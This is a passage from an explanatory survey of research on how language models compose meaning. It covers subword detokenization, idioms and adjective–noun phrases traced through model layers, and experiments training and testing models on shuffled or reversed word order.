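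The newer models also matched human ratings better than BERT did, though the correlations were still modest. Their scores correlated with people's ratings of how predictable a compound's meaning is at 0.28 for Google, 0.23 for OpenAI and 0.22 for Mistral, compared with −0.11 for BERT. Since the test used compounds rather than idioms with matched controls, we can't tell how much of the improvement over Liu and Neubig's results comes from better models.

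The functions worked just as well on 10,000 invented compounds, such as "zoodough". With Mistral's vectors, the sum had a similarity of 0.862 for these, compared with 0.854 for real compounds. Nagar and colleagues infer that compositionality comes from the models' architecture, not from their training, but this doesn't follow, because training could teach a model a general way of combining words that also works on new ones. The results from Guo and colleagues suggest that training does matter, since an untrained BERT with the same architecture did no better than chance.

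### Word pieces

Models also have to combine units smaller than words. Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, used 3,432 English words that are each a single token but can also be split into two shorter tokens, such as "limit" into "li" and "mit". They tested Llama 3 and 3.1, Aya Expanse, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Falcon, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

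They ran the pieces and the whole word through the model separately and combined the vectors of the pieces. Using 2,745 of the words, they fitted a single rotation (or reflection) that brought the combined vectors as close as possible to the whole-word vectors. They applied it to the combined vectors for the other 687 and checked whether the nearest whole-word vector was the right one. This test is less vulnerable to the vectors lying in a narrow cone, because the right word has to be closer than any other word.

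Addition worked better than multiplication and absolute difference in every model, but how well it worked varied widely. In Aya Expanse and Gemma 2, the sums matched the whole words' vectors well throughout the network. In Falcon and Qwen2.5, the match was good at first but weakened in later layers. In the two Llama models, it was only moderate at the very start and disappeared almost immediately. Versions of the models without instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions) showed the same three patterns, so the differences must arise before that training. Peng and colleagues suspect that the training data causes them, but the developers haven't published enough about it to check.

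When the Llama models instead read both pieces together, the sum of the pieces' vectors matched the whole word's vector well in the middle layers. However, attention may already have moved information from the first piece to the second, so the researchers may have been adding vectors that the model had partly combined itself. The test on separate pieces alone would suggest that Llama doesn't compose words at all, but it may compose them in a way that a sum can't capture.

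Words with meaningful parts, like "prepared" and "hotpot", fitted addition better than words like "limit", whose pieces have no relevant meaning. This suggests that meaning contributes to the fit. But addition also worked to some extent for words like "limit", so part of the fit must come from something else, such as spelling.

### Adjectives and nouns

Adjective–noun phrases are a useful test because adjectives differ in how they change a noun's meaning. Nagar and colleagues combined 25 adjectives with 25 nouns and found that the sum of the vectors for "red" and "ball" was almost as close to the vector for "red ball" as the vector for "red-colored ball" was, at least in the Google and Mistral models. But their adjectives all named colours, materials, sizes or shapes, and none were like "fake", for which adding the vectors should work less well.

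Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, published in March 2026, asked instead whether models draw the right conclusions from such phrases. They used three tasks:

- AddOne: whether a sentence stays true without its adjective. A runner who set a new record set a record, but the arrest of an alleged thief need not be the arrest of a thief.
- PLANE: whether an adjective carries over to a broader category. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal.
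- CompComb: which of two words is closer in meaning to a third. "Trenchcoat" is closer to "coat" than "turncoat" is. This set has only 45 items.

The tests covered 12 models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Code Llama, Qwen2.5-Coder and Gemma 2 families. Each family had a basic version, an instruction-tuned version and a larger version. Neither instruction tuning nor larger size reliably improved results. On AddOne, the basic 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 78 out of 100, while the instruction-tuned version scored 18. On CompComb, the larger Gemma 2 got 45% right, compared with 77% for the smaller one.

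Dhar and colleagues then trained probes, small models that predict the right answer from a network's internal vectors, on AddOne and PLANE. For CompComb, they compared the vectors' similarities directly. Both methods did better than chance in all the model families, and the results changed little with tuning or model size. They conclude that the models reliably represent how the words combine but don't reliably use this in their answers.

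The poor answers may not measure composition well, though. Five models scored exactly 33.33 on PLANE, which is what a model would score by always giving the same answer if half the correct answers are yes. Three models each scored 78.49 on AddOne, probably because they also gave the same answer every time. If so, some of the best AddOne scores came from models that weren't distinguishing between phrases, and the large drop after tuning may reflect a change in how the model responds to the question.

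The probes have the opposite problem, because they could do well even if the model had never combined the adjective with the noun. They were trained on thousands of labelled examples, so they could have learned from the adjective alone that the answer is usually no for "alleged" and usually yes for "new".

A better test uses pairs that people are unlikely to have seen before and in which the noun matters. *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* (2025) examines whether people could draw inferences about such pairs by analogy with familiar phrases. A computer model that used only analogy handled many of the new pairs, but its answers differed significantly from people's on 20 of them. Llama 3 70B came closer to the human answers. This is some evidence that large models take account of how an adjective and a noun interact, but it doesn't show how.

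### Whether the model computes the phrase this way

A good fit shows that a phrase's vector can be predicted from the vectors of its parts, but not that the model computes that vector by applying the fitted function. In Liu and Neubig's experiment, the model can't have done so, because they got the vectors for "green eggs" and "and ham" by running each part through the model as a separate text. When BERT processes the whole phrase, the words influence one another from the first layer on, so those two final vectors never occur. The fitted function describes how the results of three separate runs, one for the whole phrase and one for each part, are related.

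A phrase's vector can be predictable from the vectors of its parts even if the model has memorised the phrase. A model that had stored "research project" as a unit would probably still give it a vector close to those of "research" and "project", because all three appear in similar texts. Invented compounds like "zoodough" avoid this problem, since a model can't have memorised them. But the tokenizer may split "zoodough" into pieces that also occur in "zoo" and "dough", in which case the vectors might be similar partly because the inputs overlap.

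A poor fit is just as hard to interpret, because the model may combine the parts in a more complicated way or draw on the wider context. Dhar and colleagues left local composition out of their tests because, they argue, a model can be compositional even if a phrase's meaning depends on more than its immediate parts.

The fits also don't show how much composition depends on syntax. Liu and Neubig used grammatical annotations to divide the phrases but didn't check whether dividing them in the wrong places would give a worse fit, so we can't infer that the models follow constituent structure. The plain sum works well, which shows that much of a compound's vector is predictable without knowing the order of its parts. However, with a similarity of 0.85, the vectors for "dog house" and "house dog" could still differ, and none of these studies compared the errors for normal and swapped phrases.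 To find out which information a model uses, researchers have to change its internal vectors and see whether its output changes, for example by activation patching, which copies a vector from one run into another.

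## How language models join word pieces and idioms, layer by layer

Word pieces are a convenient place to start because the model's own vector for the whole word can serve as the right answer. Researchers can take a word that has its own token, such as "table", and give the model "ta" and "ble" instead, as Peng and colleagues did with "limit". If the model then continues as it would after "table", it must have joined the pieces internally. Researchers call this joining detokenization. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced it through Llama2-7B, a 2023 model with 32 layers, and then through eleven other models.

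### Splits that work and splits that fail

Busigin and Pinter took 8,933 English words that are each a single token for Llama2-7B and split each word in two. They compared the model's vector at the last piece with its vector for the unsplit word, taking both from the second-to-last layer. A cosine similarity near 1 means that the model has rebuilt the word. When the similarity was higher, the model was also more likely to predict the same next token as it did after the whole word. Its top choice matched for 78% of splits in the highest fifth by similarity, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth.

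A model can fail to recognize a split word even when the pieces make sense. It recovers "advanced" from "ad" and "vanced" but not from "advance" and "d". After the second split, its predictions include "raft" and "iet", as though the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". Splitting "shown" into "show" and "n" fails in the same way. So the model isn't simply applying a grammatical rule that adds an ending to a stem.

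Whether a split works depends on both pieces. To separate their contributions, the researchers paired each split that works with one that fails but shares its first or last piece. The numbers in these examples are similarities to the unsplit word.

| Shared piece | Split that works | Split that fails | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | po + or (0.91) | err + or (0.48) | 6,409 |
| First | fo + lder (0.94) | fo + od (0.51) | 6,254 |

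Only attention moves information between positions. If two splits share their last piece, the model's vectors at that piece can't differ until attention brings information from the first piece. If they share their first piece, attention brings almost the same information in both cases, so the difference must come from how the model processes the last piece.

### "Po" and "or", step by step

The researchers count layers from zero, so layer 1 is the second layer. When "po" and "or" enter the network, the running vector at "or" is the same as it would be if "err" came before it. Layer 0 adds nothing from "po" that affects the outcome. In layer 1, attention adds information from "po" to the vector at "or", and the MLP then processes the combined vector. By layer 2, the vector at the last piece contains most of what the model needs to rebuild the word.

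Busigin and Pinter established this with activation patching. They ran the model on "po" and "or" and saved the vector that layer 1's attention adds at the last piece. They then ran it on "err" and "or" and put the saved vector in the same place. If the saved vector matters, the result should be more similar to "poor". Across the pairs with the same last piece, the average similarity to the word from the successful split rose from 0.44 to 0.69. The successful splits averaged 0.91, so the patch closed 53% of the gap. No other single attention or MLP output closed as much. A vector saved from an unrelated word closed only 8%.

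The pairs with the same first piece gave the opposite result. Copying layer 1's attention output from the "folder" run to the "food" run closed 1% of the gap, since that output was nearly identical in both. Copying layer 1's MLP output closed 53%. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention carries a signal from the first piece and that the MLP combines it with the last piece.

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, each computing its own queries, keys and values. Three heads in layer 1 closed 39% of the gap by themselves, yet their output only weakly resembles the starting vector of the whole word (cosine similarity of about 0.05). Almost all of their effect comes from the values at the first piece, and copying their queries, keys or attention weights changes very little. These heads therefore seem to draw on the first piece in both runs, and the outcome depends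 on which piece is there.

The evidence about the MLP is less direct. Removing its output lowers the similarity of successful splits from 0.95 to 0.78, the largest drop for any layer's MLP, although removing layer 0's has a similar effect. But the patch from "folder" to "food" may partly transfer information about "lder" alone, because the "food" run never contained that piece. A patch from another word with the same ending, such as "holder" ("ho" and "lder"), would show how much of the 53% depends on the combination. The control used unrelated words, which closed 12%.

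### Two words instead of two pieces

The attention patch has much less effect on separate words than on split words. Busigin and Pinter built 1,000 two-word sequences and paired those with the same second word, such as "the cat" and "a cat". No single token represents these sequences, so they measured similarity to the vector at the end of the run they had copied from. On this measure, copying layer 1's attention output closed 6.2% of the gap for separate words and 50.8% for split words.

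Busigin and Pinter take this as evidence that the effect is specific to detokenization. However, each percentage is a share of that condition's own gap, so the first word may still influence the second a good deal through other layers. They also describe their word pairs as requiring no composition, which is debatable for "the cat" and would be wrong for "tasty apple". The split words were selected for a large difference between success and failure, which may exaggerate the contrast. Still, the model clearly doesn't join every pair of neighbours in this early and concentrated way.

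In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) found a matching pattern in the same model's attention weights. In the first two or three layers, the last piece of a two-piece word attends more strongly to the token before it than a whole word does. In later layers, whole words attend more strongly to the preceding token than last pieces do. We would expect this if the model first joins pieces into words and then relates the words to one another, although attention weights alone can't prove that it does.

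### Longer words and other models

Words with more pieces take more layers to join. Busigin and Pinter copied the entire running vector at the last piece and found the first layer at which this closed 80% of the gap. That was layer 2 for two-piece words and layer 6 for six-piece words. Distance from the last piece also matters. In three-piece words, a difference in the first piece took until layer 5 to reach 80%, while a difference in the middle piece took until layer 3.

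The middle pieces also pass information along. When the researchers replaced the vectors at all the middle pieces with those from a failed split, the similarity at the last piece fell by up to 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words. Each middle piece mattered for only two or three layers, and pieces further along in the word mattered in later layers.

All twelve models showed both the attention stage and the MLP stage, but the number of layers depended on how each model encodes position. The table gives results for pairs that differ in their first piece. Learned positions are a kind of additive encoding, and ALiBi lowers attention scores as the distance between tokens grows.

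| Position encoding | Models | Gap closed by layer 1 | Layer reaching 80%, two pieces | Layer reaching 80%, four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 6 | 52–83% | 1–3 | 5–6 |
| ALiBi | 1 | 51% | 5 | 17 |
| Learned positions | 5 | 2–26% | 5–10 | 11–17 |

Size, training data and tokenizer don't explain the difference. For example, GPT-J and GPT-Neo have the same tokenizer and training data, but GPT-J, which uses rotary encoding, reached 80% at layer 1, while GPT-Neo, which uses learned positions, reached it at layer 5. Busigin and Pinter suggest that a rotary head can pick out the preceding token directly, whereas a model with learned positions must first compute how far apart two tokens are. They haven't tested this, and with only twelve models, some other difference between the families could be responsible.

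GPT-2 uses learned positions, and its first attention layer still favours nearby tokens. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, examined that layer's weights without running the model on any text. The weights alone accounted for this bias and for attention that supports detokenization. Position encoding may therefore affect how quickly a model joins neighbouring tokens more than whether it joins them.

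### Looking up a word or computing it

Earlier accounts compared detokenization to looking up a word in a mental dictionary. Kaplan and colleagues split words such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts" and checked which token's starting vector was closest to the vector at the last piece. By layer 15 of Llama2-7B, the closest token was the original word more than 80% of the time. When the words contained typing errors, such as swapped neighbouring letters, the closest token was the correctly spelled word about 40% of the time. In another test, on words with endings such as "-ing", removing the MLP outputs that matched the whole word cut the share of words recovered from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number at random had little effect. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that attention gathers the pieces and the MLPs then retrieve the word from an inner lexicon.

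They also studied words that the tokenizer always splits, which Busigin and Pinter had to leave out because there is no whole-word token for comparison. They inserted the vector from the last piece into a prompt that asked the model to repeat a word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model produced the right word, piece by piece, in up to 64% of cases. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector worked, which may mean that the lexicon doesn't contain them.

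Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, found another sign of stored units in two Llama models. They trained probes to identify the current and preceding tokens from the vector at each position. In the early layers, the probes' accuracy dropped sharply at the last token of a split word, or of a name such as "Star Wars", but not at other tokens. The researchers call this erasure and suggest that the model replaces the separate tokens with an entry from an implicit vocabulary. That vocabulary might include longer expressions, since their method picked out sequences such as "gold medalists" and "thank you for your understanding" in Llama-3-8b. However, the method missed nearly all the names and split words they were looking for.

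"Erasure" may be too strong a word, since the model in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment could often write out all the pieces from a single vector. More likely, the vector comes to identify the whole word, and the model can recover the pieces from that, much as a person who knows a word can spell it.

Busigin and Pinter reject the idea that the MLP retrieves a discrete entry. They multiplied the output of layer 1's MLP by factors from 0 to 4. Similarity to the whole word rose until the output reached its normal strength and then declined, with no sudden jump. This doesn't rule out a lookup, because scaling a retrieved vector would also change the similarity smoothly. Varying the MLP's input instead of its output would be a better test for a threshold.

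The two accounts are also closer than they seem. Kaplan and colleagues call their lexicon "soft", meaning that the model builds a word from several vectors and may store it in more than one layer. An MLP could do this through a continuous calculation whose weights contain information about particular words. Some newer models also have explicit lookup tables for short token sequences, which take over some of this processing from the early layers.

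### Idioms

Idioms fall between split words and new phrases, because their parts are ordinary words but the model must have stored the meaning of the whole. In *Anatomy of an Idiom*, Gomes (2025) traced eight English idioms through Gemma 2-2B. One test compared the vectors at the end of "That was a piece of cake" and "That was easy". By layer 4 their similarity was about 0.6, while versions with one word changed, such as "a slice of cake", stayed below about 0.45.

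Gomes then used path patching, which replaces individual connections between parts of the network. The method replaced as many connections as possible with those from a run on a changed version of the phrase, such as "a slice of cake", and kept the ones whose replacement clearly altered the similarity. The attention that mattered between the words of an idiom was mainly in layers 0 to 2, and almost all of it was at the last word. The figurative meaning emerged in layers 3 to 5. Attention therefore seems to collect the words before later processing integrates them, the same order as in detokenization but over more layers. The evidence for integration is indirect, though, because it comes from when the similarity rose. Gomes patched only connections between words, not the MLPs.

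One head in layer 2 contributed to six of the eight idioms. Gomes calls this and a few others "Idiom Heads", but found no general marker of idioms that they respond to. In the layer 2 head, the query at "bucket" matched the key at "kicked" with a score of 72, compared with 10 for "missed" and 22 for "faced". When "buckets" or "pail" replaced "bucket", the match with "kicked" was still 66 on average. The head would presumably also attend to "kicked" in "kicked the pail", so other parts of the network must distinguish the idiom from the literal phrase. Gomes didn't run the analysis on literal phrases, so these heads may simply connect words that often belong together.

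Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, tested 245 idioms, mainly in Llama3.2-1B, with openings such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so". A continuation like "old" or "sick" fits the figurative meaning, and "angry" fits the literal one. The researchers replaced the attention output at the idiom's tokens with its average over all the idioms. In layer 1, this lowered the study's score for figurative continuations by 0.30 and raised the literal score by 0.16. The same replacement had little effect from layer 4 on.

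The same intervention did much less damage to literal paraphrases such as "He would kick the container because he was so". A stored phrase therefore seems to depend more on early joining than a literal one does. One reason may be that "kick" already suggests anger, so the model can predict a sensible continuation without building a vector for "kick the container". Oh and colleagues also found that the model keeps an idiom's literal meaning available. A direct route from the idiom's words to the final prediction favours the literal reading, while a route through the next word, "because", favours the figurative one.

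### Composing a new phrase

Nobody seems to have traced an unfamiliar phrase like "tasty apple" through both stages, as Busigin and Pinter did with split words. Dhar and colleagues found that information about adjective–noun phrases is usually easiest to read from a model's middle layers, which would be later than detokenization. But they say their probes don't show whether the model uses this information, and they suggest causal tests such as activation patching to find out.

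Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied ordinary phrases in which the first word changes how we understand the second, such as "marinated lamb" (meat) and "friendly lamb" (an animal). They measured how far apart a model's vectors for "lamb" were in such pairs and how well these distances predicted people's ratings of how related the meanings were. They then disabled the attention heads that attended most reliably from the noun to its modifier. In a model with 14 million parameters, this removed about 21 percentage points more of the original predictive power than disabling other heads in the same layer. In a model with 410 million parameters, the difference was less than one percentage point, and it disappeared in the layer that best matched human ratings.

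These heads find the modifier in different ways. When Rivière and Trott changed "friendly lamb" to "friendly sort of lamb", one of the two main heads in the small model attended mostly to "of", so it had probably been attending to whatever word came just before the noun. The other still attended to "friendly", as did several heads in the larger model. Attending to the previous word is enough for most adjectives in English, but these results show that models can also learn to find a modifier a few words away.

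Grammatical links between more distant words are also hard to disrupt. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (Timkey and Linzen, October 2026) tested four attention heads in the smallest GPT-2 that consistently attend from a verb to its subject. After "The flower by the bed is", for example, "blooming" fits the subject, "flower", while "made" fits the nearer noun, "bed". Timkey and Linzen forced the four heads to attend only to the nearer noun, then scored the model's preference from 0 (as if the nearer noun were the only noun) to 1 (as if the subject were). The average fell only from 0.94 to 0.72. On one of their two measures, redirecting these heads did not have a reliably larger effect than redirecting four random ones. They suggest that the information may also be available elsewhere in the network, and caution against treating attention patterns as causes.

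Word pieces and idioms seem to depend heavily on a few early steps, while ordinary phrases seem to depend on many overlapping ones. This may be because the model has to recognise a stored word or idiom before it can use its meaning, but can relate the words of an ordinary phrase at several points. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and interventions. Attention brings neighbouring words together in both cases, but the studies of ordinary phrases haven't shown whether an MLP then combines them, as one appears to do with "po" and "or".

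Evidence from whole sentences shows more clearly that stored units can't be the full explanation. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, address the problem that a plain sum of word vectors can't distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats". They tested whether a model's sentence vectors fit a formula that ties each word to its role:

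sentence vector = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ is a vector for a word and rᵢ a vector for its role, such as subject or object. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "dogs" is (2, 1), subject is (1, 0) and object is (0, 1). As a subject, "dogs" contributes a table with the rows (2, 0) and (1, 0). As an object, its rows are (0, 2) and (0, 1), so the two sentences no longer get the same vector. W and b turn the sum of these tables into a vector like the model's own.

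The researchers fitted this formula to seven large models, including GPT-OSS-20b. Replacing the models' vectors with the formula's changed the models' behaviour very little. The researchers could also edit the meaning of a sentence. When they moved "clever" from the subject's adjective role to the object's in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the network behaved as if the input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The formula also worked for combinations left out of the fitting, such as "scientist" as a subject when it had appeared only in other roles, which a list of stored phrases could not explain.

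The roles are grammatical, which gives some support to syntax-driven composition. But McCoy and colleagues' formula describes the finished vector, not how the model matched "clever" to its noun. In a normal English sentence, the noun usually comes right after the adjective, so a model could assign the role from grammar or just from position. Researchers need text with the words out of order to tell which one the model uses.

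## Language models trained and tested on reordered text

Reordered text can show whether a model needs word order to work out which noun an adjective like "clever" describes. Researchers have reordered text during pretraining, when a model learns from a large collection of text; during fine-tuning, when it learns a particular task from labelled examples; and during testing. The stage matters because a model trained on scrambled text may handle it well even if a model trained on normal text can't.

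### Pretraining on shuffled sentences

*Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021) suggested that word order in pretraining matters surprisingly little. Sinha, Jia and colleagues pretrained several copies of RoBERTa, a BERT-like model with 125 million parameters, on books and Wikipedia. For one copy, they shuffled each sentence so that no word kept its place. For others, they shuffled groups of two, three or four words and kept the order within each group. They then fine-tuned every copy on normal sentences from GLUE, a set of tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, and from PAWS, which asks whether two sentences with nearly the same words mean the same thing.

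The model pretrained on fully shuffled sentences scored only 3.3 points lower on average than the normal one. Even on PAWS, which was designed to require word order, it scored 89.7%, compared with 94.5% for the normal model. A model pretrained on normal sentences but without position encoding scored 57.2%. So the model needed a way to represent word order, but it could learn most of what these tasks required about order during fine-tuning. Sinha and colleagues concluded that pretraining helps mainly by teaching a model which words occur together.

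Without fine-tuning, shuffling did much more damage. In one test, the model had to choose the verb form that agrees with the subject when another noun came between subject and verb. The model trained on normal text was right 91% of the time and the one trained on shuffled text 59%, where chance is 50%. Even a model trained on words drawn at random according to their frequency did better than the shuffled one, at 65%. Probes for whether two neighbouring words had changed places were 82% accurate with the normal model's vectors and 58% with the shuffled model's.

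### What the shuffled models could still learn

A year later, in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) pointed out that Sinha and colleagues had shuffled the words before the tokenizer split them into pieces. The pieces of a long word therefore stayed together in the right order, so attending to neighbouring tokens still helped the model. Short sentences also kept some of their original word pairs by chance.

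Ravishankar and colleagues trained a probe to tell which of two words came first in a normal sentence. With 2,000 training examples, the probe was right 66% of the time using the shuffled model's vectors, 82% using the normal model's, and 50% using vectors from the model without position encoding. They took this as evidence that the shuffled model had information about natural word order. But the shuffled model was given normal sentences in this test, so its vectors could contain each word's position even if it had learned nothing about English word order.

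Their tests on harder tasks are more convincing. WinoGrande, for example, contains sentences like "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", where a reader has to know who did the explaining to work out who "he" is. The table combines results from both studies. All the models were fine-tuned on normal text except in the agreement test.

| Test | Normal pretraining | Groups of four words shuffled | Single words shuffled | No position encoding |
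|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.7 | 57.2 |
| ReCoRD (reading comprehension) | 73.5 | 64.6 | 61.1 | 23.8 |
| WinoGrande | 62.9 | 59.5 | 55.7 | 52.7 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 91.2 | 66.9 | 59.0 | |

Keeping groups of four words intact was enough for PAWS, but scores still fell by 9 points on ReCoRD and 24 on agreement. Local order is therefore mostly enough for some tasks, but not for those that depend on how distant parts of a sentence are related.

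We can't tell from good scores on shuffled text whether a model has combined the words by meaning or put them back in order. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) demonstrates the second possibility, with repairing the order and doing the task as separate steps. Shuffling the input lowered scores on nearly all GLUE tasks, but the loss was small or absent when a pretrained language model first searched for the most likely order. This repair works because the order of a typical English sentence can usually be worked out from its words.

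The dispute has since faded without a clear resolution. *Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024) reports that a retest of Sinha and colleagues' models on word analogies again found only slight differences between most of the shuffled models. It lists the same competing explanations as before: the tasks may not need word order, the models may not use it, or shuffling may leave the essential parts intact.

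### Neighbouring words or neighbouring letters

Clouâtre, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *Local Structure Matters Most*, tried to separate local from global order. They trained models on normal GLUE text and tested them on about 50 versions of it with words, word pieces or single characters rearranged. Their local measure is based on how many pairs of neighbouring characters remain intact. Their global measure is the average distance the characters move, as a share of the text's length.

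Shuffling the words of "The scholar is typesetting" into "scholar typesetting is The" moved the characters by 29% of the text's length but left the local score at 0.92 out of 1. Swapping neighbouring characters, which gave "heT cshlori sa typeesttnig", moved them by only 4% but reduced the local score to 0.32. Across all the versions, accuracy closely followed the local score and was only weakly related to how far the characters moved. This held for Transformers and older kinds of network, including some that read single characters. The follow-up *Local Structure Matters Most in Most Languages* (2022) extends the method beyond English.

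Rearranging whole words never changes the local measure much, so most of the differences in it come from scrambling letters inside words. The experiments therefore show that models need intact spelling, but they provide little evidence about whether the order of neighbouring words matters more than the order of distant ones.

### Languages that people couldn't learn

Since then, researchers have turned from test scores to learnability, meaning how well a model predicts text in a new order after training on it. The linguist Noam Chomsky and others had claimed that language models learn languages that are impossible for humans as easily as they learn possible ones. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested this claim in *Mission* by applying various rules to alter an English corpus and training small GPT-2 models from scratch on each version. The table shows how some of these rules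 change "He cleans his very messy bookshelf." GPT-2's tokenizer splits "bookshelf" into "books", "he" and "lf", and the rules move these pieces separately.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Fixed shuffle within windows of three tokens | his He cleans books very messy . he lf |
| Every other token first, then the rest | He his messy he . cleans very books lf |
| Fixed shuffle of the whole sentence, depending on its length | He messy . lf his very books cleans he |
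| Reversal | . lf he books messy very his cleans He |

They measured learning with perplexity, the exponential of average surprisal. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Perplexity was highest for random shuffles, which differed from sentence to sentence, followed by fixed shuffles of whole sentences and then shuffles within windows, where smaller windows gave lower perplexity. Every shuffled version had higher perplexity than normal English. Reversed text came close to its control, English with an added marker.

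The random shuffles are an unfair comparison because they add uncertainty that no learner could remove. A sentence of eight different words has 40,320 possible orders, so shuffling it at random can add up to about 15 bits of uncertainty. The fixed shuffles are better evidence because a perfect learner could undo them.

Kallini and colleagues also tested rules that require counting. They moved the marking of a verb's number and tense to a separate token, placed either right after the verb or four words later. GPT-2 learned both rules but predicted the marker better when it came right after the verb. The researchers attribute their results to a preference for information locality, the tendency for words that help predict each other to appear close together.

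Results from other languages are mixed. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) adds eight languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian, and one of its rules swaps each token with its neighbour. Martins, Jumelet and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models*, report that this study found no consistent preference for natural languages, but that a 2025 study by Xiulin Yang and colleagues found a moderate one.

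Larger models seem to handle altered text better. In *Scaling Makes It Possible* (November 2026), Jia, Zhang and colleagues trained models of up to 14 billion parameters on the same kinds of altered English. The table shows how much higher perplexity was on the altered text than on the matching normal text.

| Rule | GPT-2, 0.1 billion | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
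|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal of part of the sentence | 10% | 7% | 6% | 3% |
| Every other token first | 30% | 15% | 13% | 10% |
| Fixed shuffle of the whole sentence | 58% | 37% | 22% | 17% |
| Random shuffle | 84% | 92% | 34% | 39% |

Full reversal raised GPT-2's perplexity by only 1% and slightly lowered Llama's. Jia and colleagues conclude that larger models rely less on grammar and more on meaning. But the Llama and Qwen models had trained on 9 to 18 trillion tokens before they saw any altered text, so the comparison doesn't isolate size. The smallest Qwen model had smaller gaps than a Llama model six times as large, which suggests that other differences between the families matter at least as much. Random shuffling remained hard for every model, probably because it destroys information. If a shuffle turns "The earth revolves around the sun" into "The sun revolves around the earth",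 a reader can't tell which one the writer meant.

### Measuring local predictability

Someya and colleagues call their measure of local uncertainty m-local entropy, where m − 1 is the number of preceding words the reader can see:

Hₘ = −Σ p(c) Σ p(w | c) log p(w | c)

The outer sum covers every possible context c of m − 1 words, and the inner sum covers every possible next word w.

Suppose a long text consists of the pairs "salt pepper" and "bread butter", each equally likely at every step. The next word is certain after "salt" or "bread", but after "pepper" or "butter" it is equally likely to be "salt" or "bread", which is 1 bit of uncertainty. With one word of context (m = 2), the average uncertainty is 0.5 bits.

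Swapping the middle two words in every group of four turns "salt pepper bread butter" into "salt bread pepper butter". This loses no information, since anyone who knows the rule can undo it, and a reader with a perfect memory would still face an average uncertainty of 0.5 bits per word. But for a reader who sees only one previous word, all four words are now equally likely to come next, so the local entropy rises to 2 bits.

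Reversing the text, on the other hand, leaves the local entropy at 0.5 bits. The uncertainty about a word given the one before it equals the uncertainty about the pair minus the uncertainty about a single word, and reversal changes neither, because the text still contains the same pairs. The same is true for longer contexts. Mollica and colleagues' local PMI was identical for normal and backward sentences because of this symmetry.

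Someya and colleagues found this pattern in their newspaper corpus:

| Version of the corpus | Local entropy, one word of context | Local entropy, three words of context |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.67 | 2.92 |
| Reversed | 6.98 | 2.98 |
| Fixed shuffle in windows of three | 8.12 | 3.68 |
| Fixed shuffle in windows of seven | 8.47 | 4.03 |
| Fixed shuffle of the whole sentence | 8.77 | 4.60 |

The small increase for reversed text probably comes from how sentences begin and end. Local entropy predicted learning about as well for LSTMs as for Transformers. LSTMs are an older kind of network that reads one word at a time and must carry what it has read forward in a summary. Since the same texts are hard for both kinds of network to learn, the preference for local predictability probably doesn't come from a memory limit like the LSTM's. It may come from predicting text from left to right, or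 from short contexts recurring more often, which makes them easier to learn from.

### From normal order to reversal on one scale

Different shuffling rules are hard to compare with one another. Martins and colleagues therefore used a single number, θ, to move gradually from normal order through local shuffling to complete irregularity, and then on to reversal. The probability of an order π is

P(π) = e^(−θd) / Z

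where d is the number of neighbour swaps needed to restore the original order, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A large positive θ keeps the original order, and a small positive θ shuffles words locally. At θ = 0 every order is equally likely, and a large negative θ reverses the sentence.

At θ = 1, a three-word sentence keeps its original order with a probability of 49%. Each order one swap away has a probability of 18%, each order two swaps away has 7%, and the reversal has 2%. A 12-word sentence at θ = 1 averages about six swaps, close to the five- and seven-swap conditions in the brain-imaging experiments. At θ = 1, "The robot paints the cat" might become "robot the paints cat the", and at θ = −7 it would almost certainly be reversed to "cat the paints robot the".

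Martins and colleagues drew one word order for each sentence length and applied it to every sentence of that length, so a model could in principle learn the rule. They moved whole words, which kept word endings intact. The text came from European Parliament speeches in ten languages. For each language, they trained small Transformers with 50.5 million parameters from scratch at 28 values of θ, five times each, for a total of 1,400 models. They tested each model on text reordered in the same way as its training text.

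In every language, surprisal rose as word order became less regular, and it was highest around θ = 0. Reversal had very little effect. Surprisal at θ and −θ differed by a median of 0.096, about 6% of the increase that fully irregular order caused, and it was slightly lower for the reversed versions.

Part of the reason may be that irregular orders require a model to learn more rules. Reversal is a single rule for sentences of any length, whereas irregular orders use a different rule for each length from 1 to 80 words. A model that reads from left to right can't know a sentence's length in advance, so it can't be sure which order applies. Martins and colleagues acknowledge this problem in general terms. But the problem doesn't explain all the evidence for a preference for local predictability, because Someya and colleagues' window shuffles hardly depend on sentence length and still made learning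 harder.

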